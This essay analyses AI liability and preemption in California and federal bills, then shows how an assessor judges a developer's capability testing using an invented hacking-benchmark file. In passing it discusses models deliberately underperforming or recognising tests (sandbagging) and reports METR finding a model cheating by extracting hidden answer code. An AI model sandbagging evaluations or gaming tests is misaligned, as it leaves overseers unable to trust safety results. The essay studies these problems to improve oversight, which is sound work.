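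The bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, agreed to replace the defence with a rebuttable presumption that the developer had taken due care. This gave developers less protection than it sounds, because a victim who sues for negligence in California already has to prove a lack of care, and could have overcome the presumption with admissible evidence that the court found contrary to it. An expert's statement that the tests were too weak might have been enough.

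The presumption was later removed too. The version described in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission* (2026) contained no protection from lawsuits. The final law keeps audits voluntary and gives the state until 2028 to set up a system for designating expert auditors. Under the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an audit that follows a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. This is the usual American rule, whereas about 17 months earlier the bill had offered full protection.

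The clause makes "the fact that an audit has been performed" relevant but doesn't mention what the auditor found. A developer whose audit uncovered serious weaknesses could still tell a jury that it had commissioned one. A judge would almost certainly let the victim introduce the findings, but a drafter who copies the clause should add a reference to the audit's results.

Another California law, AB 316, affects what weak testing is worth in court. It prevents a company from arguing that its AI caused the harm autonomously, but GovBuddy's *AB 316* shows that the law leaves other defences open, including evidence about whether the harm was foreseeable. A developer that tested thoroughly and found nothing can fairly argue that it couldn't have foreseen the harm, but one that barely tested shouldn't be able to, because it failed to foresee the harm only through lack of effort.

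### Liability and state law in the FRONTIER bill

The FRONTIER bill protects assessors, but not developers, from lawsuits. Under section 5(q) of the July text, now before the U.S. House of Representatives, only people who suffer serious physical injury, or the representatives of people who die, can sue a licensed IVO over a catastrophe involving a model it assessed. They must prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. If the IVO followed its obligations and the Under Secretary's guidance, the court must find no wilful misconduct. Nobody can sue the IVO over property damage, so a company that lost $1 billion could not sue even if the IVO had deliberately ignored a danger.

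Some protection from liability is sensible, because a small assessor couldn't pay for a catastrophe or easily insure against one, and few organisations might apply for a licence without it. But a cap on damages at, say, ten times the assessor's fee would let the assessor stay in business and still give it something to lose.

The bill contains no compliance defence for developers. They can face civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation for each day it continues. Victims have no right to that money under the bill, so the family in the hospital case would have to sue under state law. Section 9(c) preserves generally applicable state laws that don't target AI developers. This should include ordinary negligence and product liability, but *Riegel* treated negligence duties as state "requirements", so a drafter could remove any doubt by naming both.

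A favourable IVO report would probably be evidence for the developer. But it shouldn't count for much in deciding whether the developer tested enough, because the bill's comparison of benefits and risks doesn't cover whether another test would have been worth its cost.

#### Which state laws the July text would displace

Section 9(b) would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. According to the July summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the clause is aimed at laws such as California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. California could argue that SB 53 isn't "new" because it was already in force, and the bill doesn't define the word.

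The clause's transparency area covers the disclosure of test methods and results, and its audit area covers assessments by outsiders. Read literally, neither covers a state law that only requires developers to make 100 attempts per task. But the state couldn't require developers to report the results or have an auditor check them, so it would find the law very hard to enforce.

The bill's coverage of state laws has changed repeatedly. A June discussion draft would have displaced state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The July bill covers fewer subjects, which won over the consumer group Public Knowledge, Rep. Trahan's office reported. But ARI objected that the July clause never expires and would take effect immediately, while the private market for assessments would take years to develop. The text supports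 the objection, because section 9 contains no delay, while developers would have a year after enactment to publish their frameworks and the largest would have a further period before they needed an IVO. A state might therefore be unable to enforce its own law for at least a year before the federal duty began.

#### The change to a federal floor

Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that Trahan's summary of 19 November 2026 turns the clause into "floor preemption", which would let state laws more protective than the bill survive. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its current term ends in early January, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

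The updated bill will need to define "more protective". Suppose the federal regulator requires 100 attempts at each task with 50 million tokens each, and a state requires 200 attempts with 25 million. The total number of tokens is the same, but the state's test is better at finding abilities that appear only occasionally, and it may miss those that need a long run. A developer could argue that the state law isn't more protective and so doesn't bind it. The simplest solution is to let a state add any test that a developer can run without violating the federal requirement.

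Letting states require more tests than federal law does leaves open whether passing the federal tests protects a developer in a lawsuit. Congress could let California require more tests and still give developers that pass the federal ones a defence against victims' lawsuits. It could also override every state testing law and leave negligence claims untouched. The bill should address state testing laws and the effect of compliance on lawsuits in separate clauses.

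### The case for certainty

Developers can reasonably complain if they are sued after doing what the law required. With hindsight, a jury can easily identify the missing test, but the developer had to choose among hundreds of possible ones. Juries in different states may also disagree about the same testing programme. Rep. Obernolte's office promised developers "clear rules of the road". Academics and civil society experts who supported the original SB 813 told California's senators that widespread adoption of AI depends on legal and regulatory clarity.

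CCIA, a trade group for technology companies, estimated in 2025 that displacing state AI laws would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. As Broadband Breakfast notes, about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that CCIA expects from faster adoption of AI, and the estimate depends on the group's own assumptions. It also covers state AI laws in general, so it gives almost no information about the cost of letting victims sue a few frontier developers.

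The Consumer Attorneys of California answered the argument for certainty in their letter on SB 813, which the California Senate Judiciary Committee quotes. They argued that a company can already use its compliance with good requirements to show that it was careful, and that victims shouldn't lose their rights because a certifier's requirements are poor. The main advantage of treating compliance as evidence is that better tests give a company more protection, whereas a safe harbour gives the same protection even if the test is out of date.

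Strict regulation can also coexist with liability. In a June 2026 essay quoted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued that frontier models should have to pass testing and auditing before release, as aircraft do. Aircraft makers need federal approval for their designs, but a federal appeals court held in 2016 that crash victims could still sue over an approved engine. Manufacturers have kept building aircraft under both regulation and liability, although Congress limited lawsuits over older small planes in 1994 after production collapsed.

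A safe harbour is easier to defend if the regulator examines each model as deeply as the FDA examined the catheter in *Riegel*, keeps its tests current and provides another source of compensation for victims. Current AI proposals don't meet these conditions. For now, the evidence and the economics both support treating the required tests as a minimum, so that passing them is evidence of care but not a complete defence. Developers can still get some certainty from approved test plans and grace periods, which protect them from fines without affecting victims' claims.

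The redrafted clause in the section on vagueness doesn't mention lawsuits, so a drafter could add:

> (9) This section sets minimum requirements, and further testing does not conflict with its purpose. In a civil action for harm involving a model, compliance with this section is evidence that the developer took reasonable care against the dangers that its tests measured. The court may still find that the developer should have done more.

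The first sentence guards against the argument that succeeded in *Geier*. The words "dangers that its tests measured" prevent a developer from using good results on biology to defend weak testing for cyberattacks.

Suppose that in the hospital case, researchers had published the stronger method 45 days before the developer began its final tests. The 60-day grace period would protect the developer from a fine. In the family's lawsuit, the developer could present its logs and the approved plan, and the family could present the published method and its cost. The court could decide whether a careful developer would have tried the method before release or repeated the tests soon afterwards.

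## Judging whether a completed test programme met the duty

A regulator deciding on a fine, an auditor writing a yearly report and a judge hearing a victim's claim may all work from the same test records. Each has to work out how hard the developer tried to elicit the model's abilities and whether the law required more. The answer can depend entirely on which of the two sample clauses applies.

### An invented file

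Suppose a developer is about to release a model as part of a coding assistant. Customers will use it through the developer's servers and can't download its weights. The developer's safety framework treats a model as dangerous if it solves at least 40% of the 71 hacking tasks in Test T. The developer reports a score of 17%, and its file contains these details:

| Item | Details in the file |
|---|---|
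| Attempts | 100 at each task, or 7,100 in total |
| Token budget | Up to 50 million per attempt; runs without a refusal used 4 million on average |
| Tools | A command line, without summaries of earlier work |
| Prompts | One, never revised |
| Model version | The public version, with safeguards |
| Assumed attacker | A lone amateur |
| Staff | Two software engineers for four days each, neither with experience in network security |
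| Records read by staff | 10 of 7,100 |
| Time from first run to report | Six business days |
| Outside evaluators | None; the developer asked one organisation a week before launch |
| Cost of computation | $6,000 |

The model solved 12 tasks at least once, which gives the score of 17%. It refused every attempt at 39 others. On 11 tasks, every run stopped because the model reached the limit on how much text it can process at once. It failed the remaining 9 after working on them properly.

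### The verdict under the fixed clause

The developer complied. It ran Test T on the model it intends to release, made 100 separate attempts at each task, allowed 50 million tokens per attempt and reported the share of tasks solved at least once. An inspector could confirm all of this from the logs in an afternoon.

The inspector may well notice that the model did nothing in 3,900 of the 7,100 attempts. Reading "attempt" to exclude refusals, or "budget" to exclude a budget the software can't use, would serve the purpose of the clause. But the clause defines neither word, and a developer facing a fine could fairly object that it had no notice of these readings. The better course is to record that the developer complied, describe the defects and pass them to whoever can amend the rule. If the statute lets the regulator order further tests, the regulator should do so.

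A developer can also breach the fixed clause despite testing its model well. Suppose a competitor made only 20 attempts per task, but tested a version without safeguards and used better software and experienced security specialists. The model solved 45% of the tasks, so the competitor withheld it. If the competitor later released the model with stronger safeguards, without making the other 80 attempts per task, it would be in breach.

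### The verdict under the open clause

The open clause requires "at least state-of-the-art elicitation" but does not list what that includes. Appendix 3 of the EU's Code of Practice, which Samwald and colleagues drafted, is a good guide, although it binds only signatories. An assessor should begin by establishing when the tests were run and listing the methods known by then. Otherwise the assessor could easily blame the developer for missing a method that appeared later.

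#### Under-elicitation

Under the appendix, signatories must use techniques that minimise the risk of under-elicitation and the risk that the model deceives its testers, for example by deliberately underperforming.

The file fails badly here. The 39 refused tasks give no information about the model's ability, and the 11 interrupted ones give very little. If the model could solve all 50, its score would be 87%. The tests are therefore compatible with any score from 17% to 87%, and the developer's threshold of 40% is well inside that range. The file also contains no check on whether the model recognised the test and held back.

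An assessor can find out cheaply how much the refusals matter. The model needed to solve 17 more tasks to reach the threshold of 29. The assessor could pick 10 of the 39 refused tasks at random and have the developer run a version without safeguards 20 times on each. If the model could solve 17 of the refused tasks, the sample would contain about four of those 17 on average, with about a 0.1% chance of containing none. At AISI's average of about $10 a run, these 200 runs would cost about $2,000. The developer should also repeat the 11 interrupted tasks with software that summarises earlier work.

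#### Likely attackers and expected use

The appendix sets two minimum levels of effort. The developer's elicitation must at least match what the relevant misusers could do, and the test must match the way people are likely to use the model.

The assessor should ask why the developer assumed a lone amateur. The Code's provisions on protecting model weights describe a much stronger private group of about ten experienced professionals, who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation and already have major infrastructure for cyberattacks. That definition is about security, not testing, but it is a reasonable starting point for a hacking scenario. Ten people working for three months would put in about 600 working days, compared with the eight in the file.

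The comparison is rough, because attackers would spend much of that time on their targets, and the developer knows its own model far better than they do. Attackers also can't fine-tune a model they can't download, unless the developer sells fine-tuning as a service, so there is less reason to insist on fine-tuning here. But they can often get around refusals, so testing only the public version isn't enough.

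The mismatch with expected use is easier to prove, because the developer's own product plans show that the coding assistant it is about to sell will summarise earlier work and have a web browser. The test software had neither feature. The Code also requires signatories to consider existing uses of similar models that they know about and can't rule out for their own model.

#### Scientific rigour

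Appendix 3.1 requires tests to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means the result is as accurate as possible within the test. External validity means the result is a good guide to the model's behaviour outside the test. A test is reproducible if others can get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions.

The file does well on reproducibility, since another team could repeat the runs and would probably get 17% again, though they would also repeat the same mistakes. For internal validity, the Code suggests using large enough samples, varying the prompts and safeguards, and inspecting the records in detail. The developer made plenty of attempts but used only one prompt and one version, and read only 10 records. The tests have poor external validity because the real product will have better tools.

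Scoring can matter as much as the number of runs. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same kind of software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR found that the score depended heavily on how it detected and treated such attempts. An assessor should therefore ask for two scores, one counting cheating runs as failures and one counting them as successes. Ignoring cheating runs would be especially odd in a hacking test, because finding a hole in the test is itself a hacking skill.

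#### Staff, time and outside evaluators

Under Appendix 3.4, a testing team must combine technical skill with knowledge of the danger. Suitable qualifications include a relevant PhD, having designed a widely used test, or three years' work in a directly relevant field. The team also needs suitable access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, and engineering support to find software faults and refusals that artificially lower the score. The developer's two engineers could probably have fixed the interrupted runs if they had read more of the records, but neither knew enough about network security to judge the model's failures.

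The Code gives 20 business days as an example of an appropriate minimum for most risks and methods, so six days isn't automatically too short. An experienced team repeating a familiar test might do enough in that time. A team new to the subject would need a much better explanation for testing so briefly.

Signatories must also bring in qualified outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already considered safe or they can't find any despite searching early. The Code gives the example of a public call that stays open for 20 business days, so a single request a week before launch would be far from enough. A developer that searches properly but finds no evaluators must still allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

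The developer is clearly in breach of the open clause. The refusals alone would be enough to establish this, and the inferior tools alone probably would be too. The shortage of time and staff helps explain why no one noticed either problem.

### What the developer has to disclose

An assessor can reach this verdict only with a detailed file. Under Measure 7.3 of the Code, the report to the AI Office must contain all test results relevant to understanding the risks. It must also describe the tasks, the scoring, how the developer elicited the model's abilities, and the access and resources that internal testers and any outside evaluators had. The developer must compare scores across model versions and test settings, and with human results where applicable.

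One of the most useful requirements is a comparison between the risks with safeguards in place and the risks with the model fully elicited. The developer in the example couldn't provide it, because it never tested a version without safeguards. The AI Office would notice that gap even if the report didn't mention any refusals.

The Code's minimum of five random samples from each relevant evaluation will usually reveal a fault that affects most of the runs, but can easily miss a less common one:

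| Share of runs with the fault | Chance that five random samples include one | Samples needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 23% | 59 |
| 10% | 41% | 29 |
| 20% | 67% | 14 |
| 55%, the share of refusals in the file | 98% | 4 |

If Test T counts as one evaluation, the five samples also cover at most 5 of its 71 tasks. The AI Office can ask for a sufficiently large number of further samples, and in a doubtful case it should. The Office would be wise to choose the run numbers itself, so that nobody has to trust the developer's selection. The developer must also supply any records that materially affect the understanding of a risk, even if they were not in the random sample.

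If the AI Office considers the signatory to be acting in good faith, the signatory can submit an interim report first and the full report up to 15 business days late. The interim report has to justify the decision to proceed and describe material changes in the wider risks, but it needn't describe the elicitation. Officials may therefore read the developer's conclusion up to three weeks before they can check the testing behind it.

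Signatories also have to keep track of their reasons for relying on a particular state-of-the-art method, and give them to the AI Office on request. An assessor should ask for these reasons early, because reasons recorded before the tests are more convincing than reasons written after a complaint. The assessment may also need reopening, because the developer must update the report if better test methods give it reasonable grounds to think its justification has been seriously weakened.

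### Two assessments of real developers

#### The Future of Life Institute's comparison

The Future of Life Institute's comparison, published in November 2025, measured eight developers against a summary of Appendix 3.2. It recorded the numbers of attempts and the techniques each company had described. Anthropic had revised its prompts after studying failures in tests on biological and similar weapons, and had used helpful-only versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in those tests. In tests of machine-learning research, Google DeepMind had tried dividing about 32 hours into either 43 runs of 45 minutes or 16 runs of two hours.

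OpenAI described helpful-only versions, prompting and supporting software for GPT-5, but did not say which tests used them. This is a serious gap for an assessor, because knowing that the biology tests used a helpful-only version would not help them judge the hacking tests.

The comparison checked what companies had disclosed against a demanding text, and it is good evidence that most of them had published very little. It couldn't show what they had done privately, or how well. A company that gave its model a single broken tool and one that built excellent software could both have an entry for "tool use". Signatories send their full reports to the AI Office and have to publish only summaries, so officials can see evidence that the institute couldn't. Meta hadn't signed the Code, so the comparison judged it against an appendix it hadn't committed to follow.

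#### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes a section on misalignment, the danger of models pursuing aims their developers didn't intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this section for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They asked whether Anthropic's evidence supported its conclusion that the risk of catastrophe was low, and didn't compare Anthropic with its competitors.

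Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Elicitation therefore matters more, because an argument that relies on limited abilities fails if the tests understated them. Anthropic acknowledges that the models might have stronger "covert capabilities" than it believes, and might recognise tests more often.

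Jurkovic and colleagues relied only on the internal version of Anthropic's report, so they could assess its argument but not check the underlying tests. They described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto or redact the review, but it made no redactions and METR changed none of its conclusions. The internal version also contained examples missing from the public one, which led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it appeared from the public evidence. An assessor with only the public report would probably have judged the monitoring too generously.

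METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. In November, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), based on extensive private data about how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to the assessment, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions and a table of what it could and couldn't discuss, but readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust. Giving a reviewer more access doesn't always help outside readers, so a regulator should insist on seeing the unredacted evidence itself.

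#### A safe model can still have had inadequate tests

The October verdict addresses separately whether the risk was low and whether the developer had shown that it was. In an earlier review, METR (2026) separated these questions even more clearly. Anthropic had argued in February that the risk of Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research and causing a catastrophe was very low. Part of its evidence was a survey about the use of its models. METR criticised the survey's sample size and framing, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. On that evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It agreed only because later evidence, including its own tests, indicated that the model couldn't do such research in key areas.

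Whether a developer met a duty to test depends on the second question. If the model in the invented file turned out to be harmless, the developer would still have breached the open clause, because it released the model without finding out whether it was safe. The model's harmlessness might reasonably reduce the fine.

These reviews also show that judging is much easier when the developer makes a claim that someone can check. Cotra (2026) objects in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies don't make structured, standardised claims about risk that outsiders can cleanly verify or disprove. She adds that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful systems might try to undermine human control. Hacking tests are easier to check, because an assessor can at least rerun a task and see whether the model solves it.

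### Signs of a bad judgement

Assessors can easily mistake the number of tests for the amount of effort. The invented file contains 7,100 runs, and the developer could make it look more impressive by adding 20 more benchmarks that used the same prompt and got the same refusals. In a good assessment, the assessor explains how much of the work could have revealed the ability, what the testers changed after early failures, and whether the score was still rising when they stopped.

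Another warning sign is an assessment that finds only that the developer tested as well as its competitors. Under the Code, state-of-the-art testing has to go beyond the methods that providers accept as best, and American courts don't treat custom as a complete defence either. In the Future of Life Institute's comparison, most developers published nothing about elicitation. Competitors' practice is more useful as evidence against a developer, because it is hard to argue that a method is impractical if two rivals already use it.

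The most dangerous mistake is to treat a low score as proof of low ability. The assessor should report that the public version solved 12 of 71 tasks with one prompt and limited tools, and refused 39. Writing that the model "cannot attack computer networks" goes well beyond that evidence. It would also be a mistake to conclude from the weak testing that the model is dangerous. Because its ability is still unknown, the regulator should order new tests and keep the model off the market until it has the results.
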